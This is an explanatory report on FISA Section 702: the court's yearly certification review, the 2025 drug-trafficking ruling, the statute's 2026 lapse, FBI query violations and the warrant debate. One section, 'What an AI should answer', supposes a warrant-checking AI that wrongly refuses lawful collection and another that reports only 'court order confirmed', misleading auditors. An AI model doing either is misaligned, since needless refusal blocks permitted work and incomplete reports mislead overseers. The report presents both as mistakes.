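Other improvements would only require publishing more of what the court already knows. The Administrative Office could report how often the government added facts after the court's questions, and could count changes that narrowed the list of targets separately from those that added a reporting requirement. It could also report how often an amicus opposed the government and how the judge ruled.

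## Approving a whole programme for a year

The yearly figures on approvals and denials leave out the surveillance that affects the most people. ODNI counted only three FISC orders on Section 702 in 2025, when the government had about 350,000 targets. The court did not decide in any of them whether a particular person, such as the trader in Istanbul, was a proper target.

### What the judge receives

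On January 17, 2025, the Justice Department's National Security Division filed three certifications to replace the previous year's. ODNI (2025) lists their subjects as international terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes the filing. In each certification, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence swore that a significant purpose of the collection was to obtain foreign intelligence, that a communications company would assist with it, and that it would comply with the limits in the statute, including the ban on targeting Americans. The heads of the four agencies supported the certifications with affidavits. Each certification came with ten sets of procedures: targeting procedures for the NSA and the FBI, and minimization and querying procedures for all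 four agencies.

Two of the certifications also included a list of individuals and entities, but the NSA can monitor the trader even if he isn't on one. The analyst's assessment is enough, as long as the analyst bases it on specific facts about him and writes down the reasons. Once his emails start arriving, the NSA reviews them and stops monitoring his address if they contain no foreign intelligence. The Justice Department also reviews every one of the NSA's targeting decisions.

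Judges would struggle to do this instead. If the court's eleven part-time judges divided 350,000 targets among themselves, each would have nearly 32,000 a year, or about 87 a day, including weekends. In 2025 the same judges received 257 applications for individual orders.

The judge doesn't approve individual searches either, such as the FBI agent's search for Dana Cole.

### Testing the procedures on paper and in practice

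The judge has to decide whether the certification contains everything the statute requires, whether the procedures meet the statute's standards, and whether they are consistent with the Fourth Amendment.

Checking the certification's contents is close to clerical work, but deciding whether the procedures meet their standards takes more judgement. Targeting procedures must be "reasonably designed" to limit collection to people believed to be abroad and to avoid knowingly collecting messages sent entirely within the United States. Querying procedures must provide for a record of every U.S. person term used in a search. Minimization procedures must limit what agencies keep and share about Americans, as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows.

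A procedure can be reasonably designed and still produce mistakes. If the trader has moved to New Jersey and the analyst hasn't noticed, the NSA is collecting the emails of someone it isn't allowed to target, even though the judge was right to approve the procedures.

Most of the text carries over from year to year. The targeting procedures filed in January 2025 were identical to the ones the same judge had approved the previous September, and the judge approved them again in a single paragraph. The few changes elsewhere were small. For example, the four agencies' rules on lawyers' communications with clients used more consistent wording, and visiting staff from other agencies no longer counted as CIA personnel under the CIA's procedures. The amici saw no statutory problem with the changes. It makes sense not to review unchanged rules from scratch, but much of the value of the yearly review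 then depends on whether the judge looks at how agencies behave.

Before approving the procedures, the court must be satisfied that agencies are likely to carry them out lawfully, and it considers past violations in deciding. In March 2025 it noted that recent reforms seemed to be improving the FBI's record on searches. The court is predicting how the programme will run. It can therefore approve the procedures after a year in which agents broke them, if it expects agents to do better, but the approval doesn't make the earlier searches lawful.

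The court ruled on March 18, 2025, 60 days after the filing. The new certifications took effect on March 25, while the old ones ran until April 4, so there was no gap. The order also applied the new minimization procedures to data collected under earlier certifications, going back to 2008. Anyone checking how the CIA must handle an email collected in 2012 therefore needs both the 2012 order and the latest one.

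### The drug-trafficking certification

If the judge finds a defect, the statute requires the government either to correct it within 30 days or to stop the collection (or not start it). The judge identifies the problem but doesn't write the new procedures.

In February 2025 the court refused to approve parts of a fourth filing, Certification D, which was the first to focus mainly on the international trade in opioids, cocaine and other drugs that cause overdose deaths. Congress had added that trade to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence in 2024.

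The dispute was over two phrases in the definition of foreign intelligence. Information generally qualifies if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against a threat such as drug trafficking, but information about an American must be "necessary to" that ability.

Suppose the NSA monitors a solvent dealer in Mexico who supplies drug laboratories as well as many ordinary customers. Dana Cole buys solvent from him to clean her pumps. Her order shows what he has in stock, so it arguably relates to fighting the drug trade, but the government could manage without that information.

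The judge accepted the looser phrase for collection, because the NSA can target only foreigners abroad, but required the stricter one for searches that use an American's name and for sharing information about Americans. The NSA's and CIA's querying and minimization procedures didn't include the stricter phrase, so on February 20 the court held that they violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. ODNI (2025) called these "narrow grounds" and noted that the court found the rest of the filing generally acceptable.

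The court had approved similar procedures for the other three certifications only five months earlier, but the judge gave several reasons for treating drug trafficking differently. A target under Certification D needed no connection to a foreign power or its agents, and some of the government's examples had none. Even someone who discussed drug trafficking would probably discuss many other things too. It was "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages would not be foreign intelligence, and many of those might concern Americans. The NSA and the CIA would also come across more evidence of ordinary drug crime, which they could pass to the FBI even though the FBI couldn't search the data.

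So whether a procedure is good enough depends partly on what it will be used for. Software that compared the text of Certification D's procedures with text the court had already approved would have found a close match and missed the problem.

The judge had already asked the amici and the government whether the new drug definition also raised problems for the three renewals. The amici answered on February 11 that the court's earlier reasons for approving those certifications still held. Both sides could have filed another brief after the February 20 ruling, but neither did. The court approved the renewals on March 18.

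The government meanwhile amended the procedures for Certification D, and the court approved the certification on April 9. Only the NSA and the CIA may use what they collect under it, and the FBI may give them technical help.

The episode is good evidence that the yearly review can change the rules, but weaker evidence that the court would shut a programme down, because the drug collection was new and the refusal delayed it by only seven weeks.

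### The law lapses and the collection continues

The court renewed the Section 702 certifications for another year on March 17, 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* reported that the judge also objected to tools agencies use to filter the collected data, and that the government had until April 16 to appeal or fix the problem. The opinion is still secret. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator who has read it, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. On November 24, EPIC sued for the opinion's release.

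The court can renew a certification, but only Congress can extend the statute. Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it first to April 30, then to June 12. The second extension passed the House 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). A bill to extend it again, to July 2, didn't become law in time.

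All of Title VII of FISA, including Section 702, was automatically repealed on June 12. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), a short legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service, explains why collection didn't stop. Under a transition clause in the 2008 Act, "any order, authorization, or directive" issued under Section 702 stays in effect until its own expiry date. The repealed rules still apply to those documents, and the court still oversees them.

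Collection also depends on the companies that hand over the emails. In 2024 two of them privately warned that they would stop complying if the law lapsed, even though the court had renewed the certifications that year. A company that refused now would have a weak case. It could still challenge a directive in court, but the court could order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it didn't. The transition clause keeps companies protected from lawsuits over their help.

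A precedent dates from 2008, when the Protect America Act, the forerunner of Section 702, expired while Yahoo was resisting a directive issued under it. The FISC ruled that the directive was still valid and that the court could still enforce it. The Court of Review upheld the decision without discussing jurisdiction. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, treats the matter as settled.

Unless Congress acts, this arrangement will end in March 2027, and the government will then generally need an individual order for each target. It might get one for the trader if it has good evidence that he is buying missile parts for another country, but it couldn't get one for someone who merely receives useful emails. As an exception, the Attorney General can authorize up to a year of surveillance without a court order on communications channels that only foreign powers use, provided it is unlikely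 to pick up Americans' communications.

Congress had not renewed Section 702 by late November 2026. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress took over. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Sledge reported that Wyden and privacy advocates opposed a quick renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement.

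### What an AI should answer

Suppose that in July 2026 an NSA analyst tells a warrant-checking AI to start collecting the trader's email. The AI looks up Section 702, finds that it has been repealed, and refuses. The refusal is a mistake, because the transition clause keeps the March order in effect.

An AI that checked only for a valid order would find the one from March and go ahead, whatever email address it was given.

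An accurate answer would say that a court order authorizes the programme until March 2027 and that one of the certifications covers weapons proliferation, but that no court has approved the trader as a target. The case for monitoring him is in the analyst's written explanation. The AI can check that this explanation exists, but the explanation may be wrong. An AI that reported only "court order confirmed" would give the analyst, and anyone who later audited the decision, the impression that a judge had considered the trader.

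Whoever drafts the rule has to decide whether the AI needs a judge's decision about each target or can accept an order for the whole programme. If it needs a decision about each target, it will refuse every Section 702 target, including the lawful ones. Congress could choose that, but it would abolish the programme, and Congress should do so openly rather than through the wording of a software requirement. If the rule accepts an order for the whole programme, it should also require the AI to check that the court-approved procedures have been followed for each target, starting with the written explanation.

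The AI would also need to keep its information current. It should take the expiry date from the authorization itself, since in 2025 the new certifications took effect a week after the judge signed the order. It would need the full secret ruling, because a judge can renew a programme and still object to one of the tools used in it. It would also need any new law Congress passes before March 2027. A plain extension might change nothing, but new limits on searches could make some of the procedures approved in March 2026 out of date.

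An automatic check could be most useful on the day the order runs out. If Congress hasn't acted by then, the AI should, without waiting to be told, stop collecting from any Section 702 target it has no other legal basis to collect from.

The government might try to continue without the court, though. On June 6, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap left by the lapse. If a president signed one, an AI that required a court order would refuse to act on it. An AI that required only "legal authority" would have to decide whether the president alone can authorize this surveillance, or take the government's word that he can.

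## How FBI searches broke the rules, 2016 to 2023

From about 2016, the FBI widely violated the court-approved rules for searching Section 702 data, although the government had collected the data lawfully.

### What makes a search proper

Under the query standard, a search of unminimized Section 702 data must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information. Until RISAA changed the rule in 2024, an FBI search could also qualify if it was reasonably likely to retrieve evidence of a crime. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General divides the standard into three requirements, and a search has to meet all of them:

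1. The person searching has an authorized purpose, which means looking for foreign intelligence and not, say, checking up on a neighbour.
2. Specific facts suggest that this search will find some.
3. The search is reasonably designed to find it without pulling in a lot of other material.

Suppose the agent who searched for Dana Cole was acting on a tip from a shipping clerk who had seen her put false labels on a crate of pumps for the Istanbul trader. The FBI was already investigating the trader. The agent wants to know whether Cole is knowingly supplying a missile programme, has a fact that connects her to it, and searches by her email address, which will return her messages and few others. This search is proper even if it finds nothing, because the standard depends on what the agent could reasonably expect beforehand.

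Now suppose the FBI has never heard of Cole, and she walks into its Ohio office to report a burglary. An employee types in her address to see whether the FBI has anything bad on her. The employee has no reason to expect a search on a burglary victim to turn up foreign intelligence, so the search is improper even if it happens to return her reply to the trader.

A search can also break the rules solely because of how it is designed. If the agent with the clerk's tip had typed only "Cole", the results could have included messages about other people with that name.

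FBI staff did not have the standard written out in this form. The government had described three similar elements to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 2018, but the FBI's written procedures didn't include them, according to the court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021). For Section 702, the procedures contained only the general "reasonably likely" test.

### The vetting searches and the 2018 ruling

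For several years after 2008, government reviewers found no significant problems with the FBI's searches. Around 2016, NSD's lawyers, who inspect the searches, began to find many more violations.

In the largest early case, in March 2017, the FBI ran searches over four days on more than 70,000 email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers linked to people who had access to its buildings and computer systems. It did so against the advice of its general counsel's office. That December it ran more than 6,800 searches using Social Security numbers. The court discussed both episodes in its October 2018 opinion. Employers like the FBI normally run security checks, but having a building pass is no reason to expect someone to appear in foreign intelligence.

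The court was then reviewing the certifications the government had filed in March 2018, and it appointed three amici to help. According to *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019), the court warned the government that FBI staff did not have to write down why a search for an American met the standard, and that the FBI's records did not show which search terms identified Americans. The government sent in amended procedures that September without fixing either problem. It offered instead to have FBI lawyers approve certain batch searches before anyone looked at the results.

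On October 18, 2018, the court ruled against the FBI's procedures on two points. Congress had recently required a record of every U.S. person search term, but the FBI's log did not separate Americans from foreigners. The court accepted the query standard as written, but found that FBI staff had run so many unjustified searches that the procedures in practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It saw "a serious risk of unwarranted intrusion" into the private communications of many Americans.

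The court recommended a remedy that the amici had proposed. Before reading the results of a search for an American, FBI staff would have to write down why they expected the search to meet the standard. The court thought one sentence would often be enough.

The ruling let the programme continue. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications* notes that the court approved most aspects of the certifications. The government still appealed, and in July 2019 the Court of Review upheld the ruling on records without deciding whether the lack of written reasons was also unlawful. The FBI then added both requirements to its procedures, which the FISC approved that September.

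### Visitors, crime victims and protesters

In December 2019 the court still saw "widespread violations," but it approved the procedures again because the FBI had only just begun to require written reasons.

At the next review, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2020) wrote that the problem was "more pervasive than was previously believed". In the spring and summer of 2019, for example, an FBI specialist doing background checks searched for people who wanted to join the Citizens Academy, an FBI programme for community leaders. The same person searched for repair workers who needed to enter the office and for people who came in with a tip or to report a crime, so the burglary version of Cole's case is plausible.

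The September 2021 order describes more searches of this kind. Some used Section 702 data, and others used data from other parts of FISA, such as individual surveillance orders and business records. The government had told the court that practically the same standard applied to searches of that other data.

| Date | Whom the FBI searched for | Scale | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 to early 2020 | Victims, relatives, witnesses and suspects in homicide reports | Regular practice | Other FISA data, with similar Section 702 searches in November 2019 |
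| August 2019 | A group whose description is still secret | About 16,000 people | Section 702 |
| January to June 2020 | People due to visit a place whose name is still secret | 697 queries | Other FISA data |
| June 2020 | People arrested in connection with civil unrest and protests | 133 people | Other FISA data |
| June 2020 | Defense contractors with security clearances | At least 790 people | Other FISA data |
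| June 2020 | Employees whom the FBI might want to recruit as sources | 330 queries | Other FISA data |

The best-known case is the batch of searches for 133 people arrested in the weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. EPIC (2023) later listed racial justice protesters among the people the FBI had searched for in Section 702 data, but the last column shows that this batch ran on the other FISA data. The lesson from this case is about how the FBI understood the standard, not about Section 702 in particular.

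The FBI defended its searches for homicide victims as reasonably likely to retrieve evidence of a crime, simply because the people were homicide victims. It argued that the 133 searches met the standard because the police had arrested the people searched for and so must have had reason to believe they had committed an offence. It also pointed to information about a foreign effort to spread a message about violence against African Americans. The person who ran the searches hadn't relied on that information, so at best it was a justification the FBI found afterwards.

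In August 2019, the FBI searched for roughly 16,000 people. NSD found a proper basis for searching for seven of them, but the FBI insisted that all the searches were proper. The court called the FBI's position on the victims and the arrested protesters no more supportable than its defence of the August 2019 search.

### The Capitol, campaign donors and members of Congress

The next opinion, from April 2022, became public only on May 19, 2023. It added two groups that drew wide attention. One was people suspected of taking part in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. An FBI analyst searched for them to find out whether they had foreign ties, but NSD decided the searches did not meet the standard.

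In the other case, an analyst ran a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, explaining that a foreign government was trying to influence the campaign. That is a serious national security concern and an authorized purpose, but it didn't justify searching for every donor. NSD found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a connection to foreign influence.

The April 2023 opinion described a different mistake. In June 2022 an analyst searched for a U.S. senator and a state senator because of specific information that a foreign intelligence service was targeting both. This was a much better reason than the FBI had for searching for the donors, but the analyst used only the legislators' last names, with no other limit, and NSD again found a violation. That October another employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the FBI that a local police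 chief was violating people's civil rights. The judge's case resembles the burglary version of Cole's, because the complaint gave the FBI no reason to expect that a search would find foreign intelligence.

### Where the figure of 278,000 comes from

The April 2022 opinion is also the source of the most quoted number in this debate. RICentral's *FBI improperly used warrantless search powers more than 278,000 times in 2021*, a syndicated Fox News report, counted over 278,000 misuses of the FBI's search powers on U.S. citizens in the twelve months to November 2021. The opinion contains the number, but it doesn't say that all the searches were for U.S. citizens or that they all took place in that year. The dates also don't fit well with the FBI's account. According to WABE's *Court finds FBI improperly used surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects* (2023), officials said that the violations came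 before a series of fixes that began in the summer of 2021, months before that year ended.

Reports of violations can lag far behind the searches. The homicide searches began in late 2016, and the government told the court about them in May 2021. A total from compliance reports is therefore a total for one year only if the searches all took place in that year.

The figure also counts queries rather than people. The FBI can run many search terms as a batch job, with one action and one justification, and each term counts as a separate query. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General notes that a single improper search parameter in a batch job can produce many violations.

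Suppose an agent investigating the trader uploads 50 phone numbers. Facts in the case file connect 48 of them to him, and the other 2 belong to customers of Cole's with no known connection to him. If the agent runs all 50 under one justification that doesn't hold for the whole list, the search can count as 50 violations. If the agent had run each number separately with its own reason, there would have been 2. The same mistake can therefore look minor or widespread, depending on how the software grouped the searches.

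Reviewers have not always counted this way. In the August 2019 search, they treated the queries on the seven people as proper and the rest as violations. Batch counting also explains little of the total for the donor search, because nearly all of the 19,000 names lacked a sufficient basis. Anyone comparing two totals needs to know how many batch jobs each includes and how many of the terms were unjustified.

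The 278,000 figure may also undercount the FBI's violations. Inspectors visited a limited number of field offices, and when they found similar violations at several of them, the court inferred that others probably had the same problem. The figure is good evidence of widespread rule-breaking, but we can't use it to work out how many Americans the FBI searched for or how many had their emails read.

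### Why it kept happening

Much of the trouble came from people who meant to run the search and thought it was allowed. In 2018 the government blamed "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard, and the disputes over the 16,000 people and the homicide victims show that these weren't confined to junior staff. By September 2021 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had concluded that FBI managers sometimes defended clear violations, and that the government was "of two minds" about what the standard meant. NSD had told the court informally that its future reports of violations would leave out any disagreement by the FBI, which would make the reports tidier but hide the problem that worried the judges.

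Some FBI users didn't know they were searching Section 702 data. The FBI's main search system included it unless the user opted out, and the opt-out expired after 30 minutes. One analyst ran 110 queries for a research paper without meaning to search the unminimized FISA data. Another forgot to exclude it while checking the FBI's informants. The FBI later reversed the default. The court welcomed that kind of change but noted that it would not address the many improper searches that people ran on purpose.

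Batch jobs caused violations and also made them harder to count. They made it easy to search for a whole category of people, such as donors or arrested protesters, but a reason for searching a category often applies to few of the people in it. An analyst who had to type 19,000 names one at a time, with a reason for each, would surely have asked which ones mattered.

Another weakness was that the safeguards for Americans depended on how users labeled their search terms. From late 2019, a user had to pick from a menu whether a term identified an American, probably did, or fell into neither group. Users who chose the first option could not see the contents until they gave a justification. If an agent wrongly marked Cole as a foreigner, the safeguards would not work as intended, and the records would show a search for a foreigner, which makes this error hard to count. Before the menu was introduced,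 the FBI had argued that looking up everyone's status would slow investigations and lead staff to rely on what they happened to know.

Finally, some people misused the system for personal reasons. The October 2018 opinion mentions a contract linguist who searched for himself, his relatives and other FBI employees, though the court described only a few such cases. The FBI also searched for both racial justice protesters and people suspected of storming the Capitol, which fits a habit of searching too broadly better than a campaign against one political side. The motive affects the remedy. Punishment may deter people who search for personal reasons, but an analyst who sincerely believes the rules allow searching for every donor needs a clearer rule and someone to enforce it.

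### Patience or tolerance

After 2018 the court kept approving the FBI's procedures, in September and December 2019, November 2020, April 2022 and April 2023, although it discussed serious violations in most of those years.

One can read this as patient correction. The court identified a specific defect in 2018, and the government fixed the written rules. In 2020 the judge noted that most of the newly reported searches came before the new system and training were in place, so they didn't show that the fix had failed. Once it was clear that violations were continuing, the court issued the September 2021 order, which was separate from any yearly approval. According to Haska (2024), the order required the FBI to explain how it interpreted the rules on viewing foreign intelligence and evidence of crimes, and to assess whether its systems and practices complied with Section 702. In April 2022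 Judge Rudolph Contreras approved the programme for another year because of the FBI's latest changes. *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) reported his warning that the court would order its own changes if the FBI didn't improve. By 2023 both NSD and the court saw improvement.

A commentary at Just Security criticized the court for continuing to approve the FBI's searches even while describing the violations as widespread. The court also kept approving them although the government never applied for the court order that the law required for certain purely criminal searches.

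The November 2020 decision is the critics' best evidence. The court accepted that the new safeguards would work, relying on "the absence of evidence to the contrary." But the government had suspended its inspections of FBI offices because of the pandemic, so there was little chance of finding such evidence. The court also knew that the written reason it had asked for in 2018 had mostly become a choice from a menu of ready-made justifications. The following year, the court called it "questionable" whether picking one amounted to a statement of facts. It could have found the FBI's procedures deficient again until inspections resumed, and the 2018 ruling suggests that it could have done so without ending the NSA's collection.

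The court seems to have tolerated the FBI's violations when it gave its approvals in 2019 and 2020, because it accepted promises it had no way of testing. From September 2021 it pressed the FBI harder and got more from it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General attributes the reforms of 2021 and 2022 both to the court's orders and to direction from the Justice Department's leaders, so it is hard to know how much the court achieved on its own. Public anger over the donor and Capitol searches can't explain the reforms, because the opinion describing those searches was still secret when the FBI made them.

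## Requiring a court order before searching for Americans

The FBI searched for campaign donors, crime victims and arrested protesters without a judge's advance approval, which the law rarely required. The exception was Section 702(f)(2), which from 2018 to 2024 required the FBI to get an order from the FISC before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crime. This is the closest thing to a trial of a warrant rule for searches. By September 2023, the FBI had never applied for such an order, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

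### The order the FBI never sought

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court set out the conditions in its September 2021 order. The FBI needed permission to read the contents of messages if:

1. it had found them with a search term that identified an American;
2. the search was not meant to find foreign intelligence;
3. the search was connected with a predicated criminal investigation (one the FBI had formally opened because of specific facts) that had nothing to do with national security; and
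4. there was no reason to believe that the messages could help prevent death or serious injury.

Suppose the FBI has opened an investigation into whether Dana Cole lied to a bank to get a business loan. An agent searches for her email address, hoping she told the Istanbul trader her real sales figures. He needs a court order before opening her messages.

Small changes in the facts would remove the need for an order. If he searches a week earlier, while the FBI is still deciding whether to open a case, he doesn't need one. emptywheel's *The latest stinky 702 opinion bodes poorly for the next one* (2020) quotes the court's observation that the FBI ran "numerous" searches at these earlier stages. He also doesn't need an order if he looks only at who wrote to whom and when. And if he decides he also wants to know what Cole ships abroad, he can describe the search as one for foreign intelligence.

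The FBI's software assumed that every search was for foreign intelligence unless the user changed the setting, so an agent who did nothing avoided the court-order requirement. The court doubted that agents would change the setting, given how broadly the FBI understood foreign intelligence. In defending its searches for homicide victims, for example, the FBI suggested that they were "not entirely unconnected to foreign intelligence".

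The government reported a handful of cases in which the FBI needed a court order but didn't have one. The court blamed some of them partly on how FBI systems displayed search results, which could show agents messages they had no permission to read.

Since 2015 the court had also required reports on crime-only searches. It had accepted the government's assurance that searches for evidence of unrelated crimes "rarely, if ever" found anything in Section 702 data, and it wanted to check whether that was true. Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications* quotes the court as saying that by 2021 the government was reporting so few of these searches that the rate "strain[ed] credulity". The judge thought the government was probably under-reporting them.

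A more innocent explanation for the missing applications is that the rule covered very little. In the year to November 2023, FBI users opened the results of only 21 crime-only searches for Americans, according to ODNI's *2026 ASTR for CY2025* (2026), the intelligence director's yearly statistical report. But that figure also depends mostly on how users labeled their searches. The reported violations show that the rule did sometimes apply, and that the FBI went ahead without an order in those cases. A warrant-checking AI that relied on the purpose users chose from the same menu would have required an order just as rarely.

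### A near-ban in place of the order

In April 2024, RISAA ended the judge's role in these cases by barring the FBI from searching Section 702 data solely for evidence of a crime, even with a court order. The ban has exceptions for threats of death or serious injury and for material that the FBI must preserve or hand over in a court case. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the ban protects only Americans, but the FBI applies it to searches for foreigners too.

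Oddly, this means that with approval from a supervisor or FBI attorney, an agent can search for Cole based on a plausible tip about missile parts that falls well short of probable cause, but can't search for her at all based on strong evidence that she cheated her bank.

The court-case exception matters because prosecutors must give defendants material evidence that could help them, so someone has to look for it. The FBI ran 17 searches for Americans for this purpose in the year to November 2023, 113 the next year and 1,081 the year after. In that last year, it opened the results of 245 searches. These figures include repeated search terms.

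The ban still depends on the purpose of the search, and it does not cover a search for both evidence of a crime and foreign intelligence. NSD found no mislabeled crime-only searches in the samples it reviewed for 2025. That is encouraging, but reviewers mostly have to infer an agent's purpose from what the agent wrote down.

### Whether a search is a separate Fourth Amendment event

Campaigners want a much broader rule that would require the government to get a court order before searching for an American's private messages for any purpose. Their constitutional argument starts from the claim that collecting messages intrudes on a person's privacy and searching them later intrudes on it again. The main test of that claim is a criminal case that began in 2011.

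In September of that year, the authorities arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, at a New York airport as he boarded a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. Prosecutors charged him with trying to support a terrorist organization. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence. The government disclosed only after the sentencing that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. He withdrew his plea, failed to get the evidence excluded, pleaded guilty again and appealed.

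The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled in 2019 that the government could collect Hasbajrami's emails to foreign targets without a warrant. But it held that searching for those emails afterwards was a separate event that must itself be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) sets out the court's reasons. One was that police who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to look through it. The court also worried that Section 702 collects so much that unlimited searching begins to resemble a general warrant, the open-ended permission that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. And a search by name lets the government pull together what it holds on an American it is investigating, although the law forbids targeting that person for collection.

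The appeals court did not say that every such search needs a warrant. It thought the answer might depend on who was searching which database. It knew too little about the searches for Hasbajrami to decide, so it sent the case back to the district court.

In early 2025 the district court went further and held that a warrant is normally necessary. The government relied on the foreign intelligence exception, which allows some surveillance without a warrant if it serves a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and getting a warrant would hinder that purpose. The judge agreed that the searches served such a purpose. But they had taken place over many months, with no fast-moving threat, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have frustrated the government's aims.

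The court agreed with Hasbajrami that the agents had needed a warrant, but it still allowed the evidence because they had followed court-approved procedures in 2011 and could not have known that they needed one. He appealed again, and the Second Circuit heard arguments on April 28, 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that supports him. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled since.

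The FISC disagrees with the district court. In 2024 it held that no warrant is necessary because the targeting, querying and minimization procedures are consistent with the Fourth Amendment. The two courts considered partly different questions, since the FISC reviews a set of procedures before anyone uses them, while the district court reviewed searches for information about one man. If the Second Circuit upholds the district court, the FISC could keep approving warrantless searches, and trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could exclude evidence from those searches.

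The Second Circuit has a strong argument for treating the search for Cole as a separate event from the collection of the trader's email, because the search is about Cole and the decision to collect was about the trader. The argument that the search also requires a warrant is weaker, because the district court relied heavily on the slow pace of one investigation. Some commentators also object that the court's reasoning would be easy to get around, since the government could say in each new case that a warrant would take too long.

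Congress can require a warrant for these searches by statute even if the Fourth Amendment doesn't. It therefore doesn't have to wait for the courts to settle the constitutional question, and the practical questions are harder for it.

### Whether agents would have probable cause

The government's main objection is that agents search for Americans at the start of an inquiry, before they have probable cause. A search may be the first step in deciding whether a threat is real. If agents had to show probable cause first, the government argues, they would have to do much of the investigation without one of the tools they use to begin it.

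The ODNI figures partly support this. The FBI used 7,413 U.S. person search terms in the year to November 2025. At least 3,934 concerned a target or subject of an FBI investigation, but the FBI can investigate someone on much less than probable cause. In 2025 only 49 Americans were targets of individual FISA orders. Even if every person under investigation accounted for ten search terms, the 3,934 terms would represent about 390 people, eight times as many. The FBI may have had probable cause for some of the others and not wanted to monitor them, but it probably lacked probable cause for most.

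Another 786 terms belonged to people the FBI was mainly trying to protect, such as possible victims of foreign hackers. Suppose hackers working for a foreign government break into Cole's computer. Under the test for an individual FISA order, the FBI would have to show that Cole is a foreign agent, which makes no sense for a victim. Under the test for a criminal search warrant, it would have to show that the stored messages probably contain evidence of the hacking, which it sometimes could. So whether a warrant rule blocks useful searches depends on what it requires the FBI to show probable cause for. A rule could also let the FBI search with the victim's consent, though asking every possible victim would be slow in a large attack. In the first half of 2021, the FBI ran about 3.2 million U.S. person queries, nearly all in a few batch jobs by one user looking for possible victims of a Russian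 cyber threat.

Only 38% of searches in 2024 and 28% in 2025 returned any Section 702 data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). An agent would often struggle to persuade a judge that a search would probably turn up evidence. The government answers that an empty result can be useful because it may clear someone who only looked suspicious. For example, if the FBI suspects Cole because she shares a name with a known smuggler, a search that finds nothing may end the matter.

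One way to meet this objection is to require the order later in the process, as Section 702(f)(2) did. The agent could run the search and learn whether it found anything, but would need an order to read the messages. Searches that found nothing would never go to a judge. Even without an order, the agent would still learn that Cole had been in contact with a foreign target, which is itself private information.

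The remaining cases are those where the search finds messages but the agent lacks probable cause to read them. Here the two sides disagree about values, because a warrant rule would stop agents from reading some useful messages. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board learned of several threats to life and infrastructure since 2023 that searches for Americans had helped avert. Its public report doesn't say in how many of these cases the FBI already had probable cause, or could have used an emergency exception. Publishing those numbers would help settle the argument more than anything now public.

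Opponents of a warrant also argue that the current rules work and that malicious searches are rare. This addresses the complaint that agents break the query standard, but not that the standard is too low. An agent can follow the standard and still read Cole's messages without probable cause.

A judge would surely have refused the search for 19,000 campaign donors. But a judge who depends on the agent's account would be less likely to notice that a fact was missing, as the Carter Page applications showed. A warrant rule for searches also would not cover an agent who reads the trader's messages one by one and comes across Cole's. The Justice Department has heard anecdotally that some FBI staff may already be reading data by hand instead of searching it.

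### Whether a warrant would take too long

Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told senators at his confirmation hearing that requiring a warrant to go through Section 702 information "in real time" was incompatible with protecting Americans. The ordinary process for an individual order would be too slow for an imminent attack, because the government normally submits a draft a week before it wants a ruling.

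Few people propose to make agents wait in an emergency. Section 702(f)(2) didn't apply when the messages could help save a life, and RISAA lets agents skip the internal approvals it requires for similar reasons. The FBI didn't use the emergency exception for any of the 3,486 searches it ran in batch jobs in the year to November 2025, which suggests true emergencies are uncommon. However, FBI attorneys can probably answer faster than a court, and the figure doesn't cover searches that agents ran one at a time.

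Delay matters more in the many cases that are pressing but not emergencies. An agent with ten leads may drop the weakest ones if each needs an application, and one of those might have been the important one. Justice Department officials suspect that the paperwork RISAA requires already discourages some justified searches. Their evidence is only anecdotal, but a court application would add to the paperwork.

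### How many orders the court would have to issue

ODNI counted 278 FISC orders based on probable cause in 2025. Requiring an order for each of the FBI's 7,413 search terms would have added about 27 times that number for the court to consider. The table compares this rule with other possible rules, assuming the work is divided equally among the eleven judges, who also have cases in their own district courts.

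| What needs an order | Extra orders a year | Compared with the 278 orders in 2025 | Per judge per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every FBI search term | 7,413 | 27 times | 13 |
| Every FBI term that returns data | About 2,100 | 7.5 times | 4 |
| Every person the FBI searches for, at ten terms each | About 740 | 2.7 times | 1 |
| Every term used by the FBI, or approved or used by the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | About 15,100 | 54 times | 26 |

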